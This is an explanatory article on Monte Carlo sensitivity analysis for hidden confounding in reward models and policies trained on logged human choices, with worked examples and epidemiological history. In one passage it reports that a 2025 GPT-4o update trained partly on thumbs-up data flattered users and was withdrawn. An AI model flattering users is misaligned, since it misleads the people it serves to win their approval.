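# Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding in policies and reward models learned from logged human choices

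## Why logged human choices can mislead a learner

Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much an unrecorded influence could have distorted a conclusion drawn from non-randomised data. Epidemiologists developed it for observational studies of health. The analyst places probability distributions on the strength of the hidden influence, samples from them, and checks how much the result changes. Developers of AI systems face the same kind of problem because they train many systems on records of what people chose, rated or did, and these records omit some of the reasons for those choices.

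A log records past situations, the actions people took or the responses they saw, and the choices or outcomes that followed, and it is collected before the new system exists. The developer wants to use the log to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation to an action or, for a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), a prompt to a response. The actions already in the log were produced by another rule, called the behaviour policy, which is usually human and unknown.

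### Three kinds of log

In a log of pairwise preferences, a person has read a prompt x and two candidate responses, y and y′, and has marked the better one. Developers use these marks to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the developer has only a preference dataset gathered beforehand, it goes by the name of offline RLHF in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

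P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers typically take a language model, change its last layer to output a single number, and adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no probability, so even a perfect log cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

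A rating, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, applies to a single response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a response would receive a "Love" reaction. They then used the prediction as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, and the updated model flattered users so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes acting together, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. If that is right, part of the problem was that approval is a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted, and an analysis of hidden influences on approval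 would not have fixed it.

Demonstrations and operator decisions record what a person did, such as a writer composing an ideal answer for a chatbot to copy, a driver braking, or a doctor prescribing treatment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two ways to learn from such a log. A learner that doesn't fully know what counts as success can imitate the expert, which is called imitation learning. If the log also includes outcomes, a learner can use off-policy learning to try to find a better policy than the one that produced the data.

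"Better" needs a definition. Rose, Moodie and Shortreed (2022), in *Monte Carlo Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, work with rules for choosing medical treatments, and they define the value of a rule d as

V(d) = E[Y*(d)]

where Y*(d) is the outcome a patient would have under the rule. The value of a policy is therefore the average outcome if everyone in the population followed it. For a chatbot the counterpart is the average quality of its answers over the prompts it will receive. The definition refers to a world in which the new policy is already running, and the log comes from one in which it was not.

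### What a log must satisfy

Statisticians bridge that gap with potential outcomes, the outcomes a case would have under each available action: Y(1) if the doctor treats, Y(0) if not. Only one of them happens. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the idea to preferences by writing L(x; y, y′) for the verdict a given person would return on prompt x and responses y and y′. Each person has a potential verdict for every pair they might have seen, but the log records only one or a few of these.

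Two conditions allow the recorded cases to stand in for the missing ones. Ignorability is the assumption that, given the recorded variables X, the choice of action A is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Overlap is the condition that every relevant action has a positive probability for every kind of person and situation in the log. If both hold, and the recorded outcome really is the potential outcome for the action taken, then

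E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y | A = a, X = x]

The left side is the hypothetical average a policy-maker needs, and the right side is an average anyone can compute from the log.

A hidden confounder, written U, is an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and the outcome, which breaks ignorability. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of road or weather conditions that the car's log does not contain. The same conditions make an accident more likely, so braking can go together with crashing in the log, and a naive learner could conclude that braking is dangerous. The right-hand average is still easy to compute, and nothing in it looks wrong. As Rose and colleagues stress, nobody can verify ignorability from the data, so the assumption has to be justified by knowledge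 of the field.

Overlap is easier to inspect, since one can at least look for combinations that never occur. Literal overlap fails for text because any log contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a few underlying features, such as tone or completeness, capture everything that matters to the reader, and they require overlap only among those features. Even this is hard to satisfy, because complete answers tend to be long and a log may contain very few that are both complete and succinct.

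Their example of confounding in preference data concerns medical experts, who ask technical questions, which draw technical answers, and who also like technical answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a log holds 1,000 comparisons, 100 by experts and 900 by lay users, and that the chatbot will serve the two groups in the same proportions. A technical answer appears beside a plain one in 90 of the experts' comparisons and in 10 of the lay users'. Experts pick the technical answer 80% of the time and lay users 30%. The technical answer then wins 72 + 3 = 75 times out of 100, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted only to answer style puts it 1.1 points ahead. If all 1,000 comparisons had offered such a pair, the technical answer would have won 80 + 270 = 350 times, or 35%, and the model would have put it 0.6 points behind. The model gets the order wrong because experts made most of the comparisons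 between technical and plain answers, and the log doesn't record who is an expert.

A real reward model takes the prompt as input, which helps somewhat. If it could learn a separate score for each prompt, the score would suit the mix of people who write that prompt. But a reward model is meant to generalize across prompts, so the higher scores that technical style earned among experts carry over to other prompts too.

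### Four things that are easy to confuse

Hidden confounding is one of several reasons why learning from a log of human judgements can produce wrong or puzzling results. The others are selection effects, genuine disagreement and random label noise. These problems need different remedies, and collecting more data fixes only the label noise.

In the invented log above, the experts were present in the right proportion, and the error came from who judged what. A selection effect arises when the people, prompts or comparisons in the log differ systematically from those the policy will serve. For example, users gave "Love" reactions to about 0.1% of messages, and Han and colleagues found them clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way to sign off. A chatbot trained on these reactions learns mostly from the few users who send them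 and the conversations in which they do so. Collecting more of the same reactions does not help, but an analyst can reweight the log if it records how its users differ from the intended ones.

Logged choices can also mislead a learner when people disagree, even if nobody has made a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The term is broader than "hidden confounder", since hidden context need not influence which responses appear in the log. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Their proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, so the ranking can be undesirable even without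 sampling error or confounding. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and mildly prefer other content, the grant loses most comparisons however badly the remaining 20% need it, because pairwise choices record which response each person prefers but little about how much it matters to them. The chatbot's users are also richer than the student population, so the example includes a selection effect as well.

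Random label noise comes from slips, such as a tired annotator's mistake, a misread answer, or an arbitrary choice between two nearly equal responses. The scatter it adds to an estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves the scatter. It also causes a small bias that more data does not remove. If 10% of labels flip at random, a response that would otherwise win 80% of the time wins 74%, and the gaps between fitted scores narrow. The order of any two responses stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

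If the developer assigned each prompt and pair of responses to a randomly chosen user, expertise would be unrelated to what a person sees, and the confounding would disappear. Experts and lay users would still disagree, an unrepresentative pool of users would stay unrepresentative, and people would still misclick. Without randomisation, more data does not remove the confounding error. Ten times the invented log would show 750 wins in 1,000, the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. Liao and colleagues prove that the shortfall of their learned policy shrinks with the square root of the sample size in one confounded setting, but only after extra variables identify the causal effect. One such variable is an instrument, which shifts the action and affects the outcome only through the action. Few logs of human choices include an obvious instrument.

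### The smoking dispute

Statisticians argued about hidden confounding in the 1950s, when study after study found far more lung cancer among smokers. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Ronald Fisher (1958) accepted that nineteen investigations had agreed, but called them "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". He thought it more likely that smoking and lung cancer had a common cause, with genotype the obvious candidate. A randomised trial would have settled the matter, but no one could ban a thousand teenagers from smoking and force a thousand others to smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

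The reply came in 1959 from Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009). They asked how strong the common cause would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene does all the damage. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of smokers and non-smokers who carry it, and r₁ and r₀ the cancer risks with and without it. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then

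[r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)]

which can never exceed p₁/p₀, and reaches it only if people without the gene never get the disease. The observed ratio was about nine, so the gene had to be at least nine times as common among smokers. For heavy smokers, as Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, recounts, the ratio was about sixty. No one could name a plausible candidate.

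Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, say this is regarded as the first sensitivity analysis. They add that geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that influence both smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher had guessed. At a fixed level of smoking, carrying two copies multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.7, which is far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

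Zhang and Small also discuss a 1976 study in which Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 who did not. Average survival was about 210 days with vitamin C and 50 without. Even at the cautious end of the confidence interval, a hidden factor would have had to account for about 100 days of survival to explain the difference. But the comparison had left out the stage of the disease, and randomised trials later found no benefit from vitamin C. The threshold was calculated as soundly as Cornfield's, but it was wrong to conclude that no confounder could reach it.

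In Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis, the analyst makes that judgement explicit by writing down a prior, a probability distribution over confounder strengths, instead of asking whether a single given strength is believable. The analysis then produces a distribution of corrected results. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also replaces thresholds with probabilities, and Rose and colleagues apply the Monte Carlo version to treatment rules, which are effectively policies.

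Cornfield's reasoning applies unchanged to AI training, since the link between technical style and a reward model's scores is an association like any other. But most of his advantages are missing, because he had a single effect to explain, one proposed confounder and a risk ratio of nine. A reward model scores any response to any prompt, and the unrecorded reasons behind people's choices may differ by topic. Later training also pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so a reward error on a narrow set of responses can determine what the policy does. It is therefore an open question whether priors on the hidden confounder can bound the distortion in such a reward model or policy, and the answer depends heavily on where the priors come from.

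## How Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis works

Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis developed in the early 2000s. Carl Phillips argued in 2003 that studies should report their systematic errors as a distribution. In 2004 Kyle Steenland and Sander Greenland applied the method to a study of silica dust and lung cancer that lacked good data on smoking.

Greenland's *Multiple-bias Modelling for Analysis of Observational Data* (2005) extended the method to several kinds of error at once, using the link between magnetic fields in homes and childhood leukaemia as its example. More than a dozen studies had found a weak association, with pooled estimates of the relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3, and some groups wanted power lines moved. According to *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014), the probabilistic analysis gave intervals that easily included the possibility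 of no effect.

### A formula for the bias

The analyst first needs a formula that turns a description of the hidden confounder into an amount of bias. The simplest one takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose users either approve of a chatbot's answer or don't, and the log records whether each answer was technical (A = 1) or plain (A = 0). It does not record a trait U, which is 1 for users who know the subject and 0 for everyone else. Knowledgeable users phrase their questions in ways that draw technical answers. They also ask clearer questions, so they approve more often whichever style they get. Assume that U adds the same amount δ to the approval rate of both styles:

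P(approve | A = a, U = u) = α_a + δu

The developer wants α₁ − α₀, the difference that style makes among users with the same U. Let p₁ be the share of knowledgeable users among those who got technical answers, and p₀ the share among those who got plain ones. The approval rates in the log are then α₁ + δp₁ for technical answers and α₀ + δp₀ for plain ones, and subtracting gives

observed gap = (α₁ − α₀) + δ(p₁ − p₀)

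The last term, δ(p₁ − p₀), is the bias. It is zero if U has no effect on approval or is equally common in both groups. The analyst subtracts this term to correct the gap, but cannot determine the bias parameters δ, p₁ and p₀ from a log that does not record U.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Unmeasured Confounding with Multiple Treatments*, credit VanderWeele and Arah (2011) with a general family of such formulas. They note that the easily interpreted version needs a two-valued U with a constant effect. That is a strong assumption for preference data, where a trait often makes people like one style more than another. If U adds δ₁ to the approval of technical answers and δ₀ to that of plain ones, and a share q of all users has the trait, the bias becomes

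δ₁(p₁ − q) + δ₀(q − p₀)

Similar arithmetic applies to the invented log of experts and lay users in the previous section. Expertise added 0.5 to the technical answer's win rate, and experts made 90% of the relevant comparisons but were only 10% of users, so the bias was 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. Subtracting this from the observed win rate of 75% gives the true rate of 35%.

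### The procedure

With a bias formula in hand, the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Write down a model of U: what values it takes, how it relates to the action, and how it relates to the outcome.
2. Put a prior distribution on each bias parameter in that model.
3. Draw one value of each bias parameter from the priors.
4. Resample the log, by drawing as many records as it contains, with replacement, and recompute the uncorrected estimate from the new sample.
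5. Subtract the bias that the drawn parameters imply, and store the result.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 thousands of times, then report the median of the stored results and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, Greenland (2014) treats the range between those percentiles as an approximate 95% probability interval for the true effect, provided the analyst has prior information only about the bias parameters. Some authors prefer the more modest name "simulation interval". Bayesian sensitivity analysis also weights each draw by how well it fits the data.

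The stored result can be any quantity the analyst can correct. For a policy, it might be the policy's value or the action the policy would choose. If it is the action, the output is the share of draws in which the choice changes. When a policy makes several decisions in a row, as in the treatment rules that Rose and colleagues study, the analyst has to carry the correction through each step.

### Nine draws by hand

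A small example shows what the procedure produces. Technical answers get 70% approval in the log and plain answers 55%, so the observed gap is 0.15. Let δ be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and let p₁ − p₀ be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, with all values equally likely and the two parameters independent. That makes nine combinations, few enough to list instead of sampling. The corrected gaps are:

| | p₁ − p₀ = 0.1 | p₁ − p₀ = 0.3 | p₁ − p₀ = 0.5 |
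|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| δ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Six of the nine are positive, two are zero and one is negative. Their mean is 0.06.

The example also assumes that p₁ + p₀ = 1, so a difference of 0.5 means that 75% of the users who got technical answers know the subject, compared with 25% of those who got plain ones. The formula uses only the difference, but fixing both shares lets the analyst check that no draw implies an impossible approval rate. In this example, the implied approval rates for each style, among users who know the subject and users who don't, all lie between 32.5% and 92.5%.

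Suppose a policy must give everyone the same style. Technical answers still have the highest expected approval after the correction, but their expected gain over plain answers falls from 15 percentage points to 6. Technical answers are the worse choice in one of the nine draws, where they lower approval by 10 points. Averaged over all nine draws, that loss is about 1 point, while the loss from choosing plain answers would be about 7. Under these priors, the choice of style is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the benefit is less certain. If technical answers also cost more to produce, a developer who would pay the extra cost for a 15-point gain but not for a 6-point gain would choose plain answers after the correction.

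The choice also depends on the priors. Suppose a second developer thinks a weak confounder is implausible and drops the value 0.1 from both lists. The four remaining draws have corrected gaps of 0.06, 0, 0 and −0.10. Their mean is −0.01, so the policy should now give plain answers. Both developers have the same log, and they cannot tell from it which list is right.

### Why the procedure resamples the data

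The nine draws treat the observed gap of 0.15 as exact, but it is an estimate, and a different month of users would have produced a different number. Drawing only the bias parameters gives the interval that would be right for an infinitely large log. When sampling error and bias are independent, their variances add, so leaving out sampling error makes the interval too narrow.

Greenland works through a case in which this changes the conclusion. The study compared 775 infants who had died of sudden infant death syndrome with 797 who had not, using the mothers' reports of whether they had taken antibiotics during pregnancy. The odds ratio was 1.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.83. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means no association.) Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that confounding multiplied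 the ratio by between 0.80 and 1.33. Dividing 1.42 by those limits gives a range from 1.07 to 1.78, which excludes 1 but ignores sampling error. On the logarithmic scale, the variance from sampling is 0.0164 and the variance from the bias is 0.0168. Adding them gives an interval from 0.96 to 1.97, which includes 1.

An analyst can also overcorrect. Dividing the lower confidence limit by 1.33 and the upper one by 0.80 gives an interval of 0.83 to 2.29, which is too wide because bias and sampling error are rarely both extreme, and half the time they push in opposite directions.

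In the approval example, resampling matters more when the log is small. With 200 ratings of each style, the standard error of the gap is about 0.048. The standard deviation of the nine corrected gaps is 0.074, and combining the two gives 0.088. About 24% of the corrected gaps fall below zero, compared with one in nine without resampling, mostly because the two draws that gave a gap of exactly zero now fall below it about half the time. With 20,000 ratings of each style, the standard error drops to 0.005, and almost all the spread comes from the priors.

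Logs used to train chatbots are often closer to the larger figure, but resampling is still worthwhile for a reward model. The model has to score responses on rare topics as well as common ones, and even a very large log may hold only a few dozen comparisons on some rare topics. If each user contributes many ratings, the analyst should resample users instead of single ratings, since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

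Computing time is a more serious obstacle. A thousand resamples take a moment for a two-way table, but a reward model built on a large language model would have to be retrained for each one. Greenland's shortcut avoids refitting by drawing the uncorrected estimate from a normal distribution centred on the original value, with the original standard error as its standard deviation. That works for a single coefficient, but a reward model has billions of parameters and no simple standard error.

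### Where the priors come from

Lash and colleagues list three sources: a substudy that measures the missing variable for some of the same people, data from other studies, and expert judgement. They rate the substudy highest and think it is worth a substantial part of a study's budget, even if that shrinks the main sample. For a preference log, the developer could run such a substudy by asking a random sample of raters how well they know the subject, then estimate δ, p₁ and p₀ from those who reply. Raters who reply will probably differ from those who don't, so even these estimates need somewhat wider ranges.

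Analysts can estimate each bias parameter from other studies' data. Occasionally they can estimate the whole bias at once, if an earlier study reported its result both with and without adjusting for U. Greenland warns against using another study's 95% confidence interval as a 95% prior, because the interval accounts only for that study's sampling error and not for differences between its population and the new one.

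*A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases*, by Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025), shows how much judgement goes into choosing priors. They estimated the effect of breastfeeding on childhood asthma from an Australian cohort that had no record of high blood pressure during pregnancy. Four earlier studies put its prevalence at 3%, 6%, 11% and 17%. After consulting experts, they centred their prior on 10%, with 95% limits of 7% and 17%, so two of the four published figures fall outside it. For the association between high blood pressure and breastfeeding, the published odds ratios were 0.45, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.76. They centred that prior on 0.70, a weaker association than three of the four studies had found. There may be good reasons for both choices. They acknowledge the complication that published figures usually describe a whole population, whereas the bias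 parameters apply to people who are alike on the recorded variables.

The recorded variables can also help in choosing a prior for the unrecorded ones. If leaving out the topic of the prompt moves the gap between styles by 0.03, for example, the prior might allow shifts of about that size. *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Estimation with Time-varying Unmeasured Confounding*, by Zou, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes a related method that uses the share of variation in the outcome explained by the recorded variables to judge how much is left for a confounder to explain. Both approaches assume that the missing variables resemble the recorded ones. That assumption is doubtful for chatbot logs, which tend to contain what is easy to record, such as length, language and time of day, while a user's expertise or reasons for asking may matter far more.

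If nobody can say what U is, the analyst can put a prior on the net effect of all hidden confounding. Hu and colleagues do this with a confounding function. In the approval example, it is the approval that technical answers get from the users who received them, minus the approval they would have got from the users who received plain ones. Under the additive model this equals δ(p₁ − p₀), so the analyst needs a prior on one number instead of three. That number must lie between −1 and 1, but a prior spread over the whole range is almost uninformative. Hu and colleagues also prove that when there are more than two treatments, the bias in comparing any two depends on the people who received the others. A chatbot can answer in many styles, so a developer could not work out the bias in comparing two styles from those two alone.

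Some analysts use a default range. Zou and colleagues give the example of a uniform prior from −2 to 2 on the logarithm of an odds ratio, which allows U to multiply the odds of the outcome by anything from 0.14 to 7.4. Because this prior is symmetric around zero, draws in which the confounder inflates the result are balanced by draws in which it deflates it, so the interval widens but its centre barely moves. In the nine-draw example, the estimate moved from 0.15 to 0.06 only because the priors made the confounder favour technical answers, so an analyst who knows the direction of the bias has to include it in the prior.

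### Priors that move together

The nine draws assumed that δ and p₁ − p₀ are independent. If they instead rise and fall together, so that a trait with a strong effect on approval is also spread very unevenly between the groups, only the diagonal of the table remains, with gaps of 0.14, 0.06 and −0.10. The chance of a negative gap rises from one in nine to one in three, and the mean falls to 0.03. If a strong effect always goes with a small difference in shares, the gaps are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.10, none of them negative. Each parameter has the same prior in all three versions, so an analyst who reports only the separate priors leaves out the dependence between the parameters, which affects the lower tail of the gap's distribution.

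For preference logs, a positive correlation seems more plausible, since a trait that matters a lot to people is likely to affect both what they ask for and what they approve of. If so, independent priors would understate the risk that the order of the styles in the log is wrong.

Correlation can also narrow an interval. Haine's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the documentation for the R package episensr, has an example about workers exposed to resins, whose odds of dying of lung cancer were 1.76 times those of unexposed workers. The data did not include smoking. Haine gives the share of smokers in each group its own uniform prior between 40% and 70%, so some draws compare a group with 40% smokers to one with 70%. Groups of workers from the same place and decade probably had more similar smoking rates. A correlation of 0.75 between the two shares would halve the standard deviation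 of their difference, and the bias would vary much less. Lash and colleagues warn that leaving out such correlations can make the corrected distribution more misleading than the original confidence interval.

### Scores are not approval rates

Under its assumptions, the additive formula is exact for approval rates but not for a reward model's scores. This is because a Bradley–Terry model passes its scores through a logistic function, and averaging over hidden groups before applying that function can give a different result from averaging afterward.

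Suppose that users without the trait U approve of 20% of plain answers and 50% of technical ones, while users with it approve of 50% and 80%. The odds ratio between the styles is 4 within each group. If half the users shown each style have the trait, it does not confound the comparison. The overall approval rates are then 35% and 65%, which is the same 30-point gap as within each group, but the overall odds ratio is only 3.45. A logistic model that leaves out U therefore gives a smaller effect than one that includes it, even without confounding.

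For odds ratios, Greenland gives a different formula, due to Yanagawa (1984). The observed odds ratio equals the true one multiplied by

(1 + θ·R_A·R_Y)(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ·R_A)(1 + θ·R_Y)]

Here R_A is the odds ratio between U and the technical style, R_Y is the odds ratio between U and approval, and θ is the odds of having the trait among users who got a plain answer and did not approve of it. The formula is exact if R_A and R_Y are constant, but it is easy to misuse because θ and R_A describe only the users who disapproved. In the example above, θ is 0.625, R_A is 0.64 and R_Y is 4, so the factor is 0.862, and dividing 3.45 by it gives 4. If an analyst used the shares among all users instead, the factor would be 1 and the correction would do nothing. The difference hardly matters for a rare disease, where almost everyone is in the group without the outcome, but it matters a great deal when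 users approve of more than half the answers.

With only two styles to compare, the developer can avoid the problem by correcting the win rate before converting it to a score. A neural reward model has no table of win rates to correct. The developer could instead draw a value of U for every comparison in the log, train the reward model with U as an extra input, and average its predicted win rates over the users the policy will serve. Each draw of the bias parameters would then need its own training run.

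### Software

Epidemiologists can choose among several free tools. In the resin example, Haine runs the R package episensr with 50,000 draws. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.21 to 2.92 when only the bias parameters vary, and 1.09 to 3.25 when random error is included. Another R package, *causens* from Kuan Liu Lab, offers Monte Carlo, Bayesian and other methods, although its Monte Carlo option handles only yes-or-no outcomes. It uses the same odds-ratio formula in different notation. Hu and colleagues provide the SAMTx package for comparing three or more treatments, and Bellocco, Bottai and colleagues describe a Stata command that adjusts a relative risk for misclassification, selection bias and an unmeasured confounder.

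These tools take a small table or an ordinary regression dataset as input. A developer could use them to answer a summary question, such as whether technical answers really get more approval. To correct a reward model that takes text as input, the developer would have to write their own loop of drawing, imputing and retraining.

### Several biases at once

A log of ratings can suffer from confounding, selection and mistaken clicks at the same time. An analyst can correct for them one at a time, and Lash and colleagues advise doing so in the reverse of the order in which they arose. In a thumbs-up log, the user's knowledge first affects the question and the answer, then the user decides whether to rate, and then may press the wrong button. The analyst would therefore correct for mistaken clicks first, then for selection, and last for confounding by the user's hidden knowledge.

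The order of the corrections isn't always clear, and the result depends on it. Wijesuriya and colleagues therefore tested a method that makes them all together. In their breastfeeding study, parents may have misremembered how they fed the child or whether a doctor had diagnosed asthma, families who spoke no English were excluded, and many others dropped out. For each child, the method draws a value for the missing confounder, the true feeding history and the true diagnosis. It then gives extra weight to children who resemble those missing from the study, and fits the outcome model to the completed data. To account for uncertainty, the analyst repeats these steps with new bias parameters and new resamples of the children.

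On the real data, the joint correction and the separate ones gave similar answers. They differed more in the simulations. In a scenario meant to be realistic, breastfeeding lowered the risk of asthma by 9 percentage points. With the correct bias parameters, the joint method was off by about 1 point, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. Correcting for only one bias gave errors of 8 to 10 points, enough to make the effect almost disappear, and the intervals contained the true value only 52% to 64% of the time. A developer who corrects a preference log for hidden confounding alone could make the same mistake.

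Wijesuriya and colleagues then doubled all the bias parameters so that they were wrong. The joint method's intervals now contained the true risk difference just 29% of the time. These simulations used fixed parameters instead of drawing them from priors, so they tested the correction but not the Monte Carlo step. Drawing from priors would have widened the intervals, but wider intervals help only if the priors give reasonable weight to values near the truth.

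## What the prior adds and what the data cannot settle

A log cannot show whether the priors behind a correction give reasonable weight to values near the truth. In the nine-draw example, where technical answers had 70% approval and plain ones 55%, every draw fits the log equally well.

Take two opposite corners of the table. In the first, the hidden trait's effect δ is 0.1 and the shares of users who have it, p₁ and p₀, are 55% and 45%. Removing the trait's contribution leaves approval rates of 64.5% for technical answers and 50.5% for plain ones, so technical answers are 14 points better. In the second, δ is 0.5 and the shares are 75% and 25%. The remaining rates are 32.5% and 42.5%, so technical answers are 10 points worse. Adding the trait back gives the same two approval rates both times:

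0.645 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.70 and 0.505 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.55

0.325 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.70 and 0.425 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55

The other seven draws also reproduce 70% and 55%, because the correction chooses α₁ and α₀ in each draw to match those figures. Any log of styles and approvals is therefore equally probable under every draw, and more ratings of the same kind would not favour any of them. Distinguishing between the draws would require a different kind of data, such as ratings from users whose expertise is known, or answers whose style the developer assigned at random.

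Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general form of this argument. Split the unknowns into φ, which the data can determine, and λ, which makes no difference to the data once φ is fixed. Here φ is the pair of observed approval rates and λ is the set of bias parameters. Then, for any dataset,

p(λ | φ, data) = p(λ | φ)

His example is a survey in which 699 people tested negative for HIV, 52 tested positive and 36 had no result. If the survey grew without limit and these proportions stayed the same, the prevalence could still be anything from 6.6%, if nobody without a result was infected, to 11.2%, if all of them were. The data exclude any prevalence outside that range, but they leave a uniform prior on the infected share of people without a result unchanged.

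### An interval is not a bound

The nine corrected gaps run from −0.10 to 0.14, but the true gap could lie outside that range. If δ were 0.5 and the shares were 85% and 15%, the log would look the same and every implied approval rate would lie between 0 and 1, but the gap would be −0.20. No draw falls below −0.10 only because the analyst's list of values for p₁ − p₀ stops at 0.5.

With continuous priors, the draws usually don't reach even the largest bias the prior allows. Let δ and p₁ − p₀ each be uniform between 0.1 and 0.5. The largest possible bias is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and only about one draw in 800 comes within 0.01 of it. With ten independent bias parameters, the chance that all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion, so the most extreme of 10,000 draws could be far from the worst case. A 95% interval also excludes the outer 5% of draws.

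Sampling scenarios from a prior can give a much narrower interval than taking the extremes of fixed scenarios, as a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer shows. The study compared 367 patients with 643 controls and found an odds ratio of 2.75 (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 4.55). Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, first tried eight fixed scenarios for a hidden yes-or-no confounder, whose odds ratios with coffee and with cancer were each either 2.72 or 0.37. The lowest and highest confidence limits across the eight were 1.31 and 5.52. They then sampled 50,000 scenarios from uniform priors with the fixed scenarios as corners, and the 95% interval was 1.64 to 4.59. This is hardly wider than the original confidence interval because the priors made upward and downward bias equally likely and most draws had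 a weak confounder.

Both ranges are legitimate. The wider one allows for any of the eight scenarios, while the narrower one describes what to expect if the priors are right. A developer who wants a guarantee needs something like the wider one. Worst-case methods derive such ranges from a limit Λ on the confounder's strength.

The distinction matters more for a reward model than for a single odds ratio. If a developer had a correct 95% interval for the quality of each of 1,000 kinds of response, the true quality of about 25 kinds would fall below the lower limit. Training favours high-scoring responses, and overestimated responses would be more common among these than in the log as a whole.

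### Right on average

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. Gustafson and Greenland (2009) point out in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* that when the data do not determine the answer, no interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every possible truth. An interval based on a prior has a weaker property, which they call labwise coverage. This is the share of intervals that contain the truth when a laboratory studies one problem after another, with the true parameters varying from problem to problem. For Bayesian 95% intervals, it is exactly 95% if the true parameters vary according to the prior.

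In the nine-draw example, suppose the log is so large that sampling error is negligible. Eight of the nine draws imply a bias between 0.01 and 0.15, and the ninth implies 0.25. If the nine combinations are equally common, an interval that subtracts 0.01 to 0.15 from the observed gap contains the true gap for 89% of logs, but it always misses for a developer whose users match the ninth combination.

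Gustafson and Greenland compared three intervals in simulated surveys of 500 people, in which typically about a third did not respond. The bias parameter γ was the difference in the log-odds of the outcome between nonrespondents and respondents. The first interval used a prior that was uniform on γ between −2 and 2. The second ignored the bias. The third was conservative, designed to cover the truth at least 95% of the time for every γ in that range.

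| True values of γ | Ignoring non-response | Conservative interval | Interval from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over −2 to 2 | 42% | 99% | 95% |
| Spread over −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread over −1 to 3 | 40% | 95% | 84% |
| Spread over −3 to 3 | 30% | 93% | 80% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 95% | 71% |
| Average length | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The last case, γ = 2, is at the edge of what the prior allows. The interval covers the truth 95% of the time when averaged over the prior, but only 71% of the time at this edge. For intervals meant to cover the truth 80% of the time, coverage at the edge fell to 31%. Even so, the interval from the prior did far better than the one that ignored non-response.

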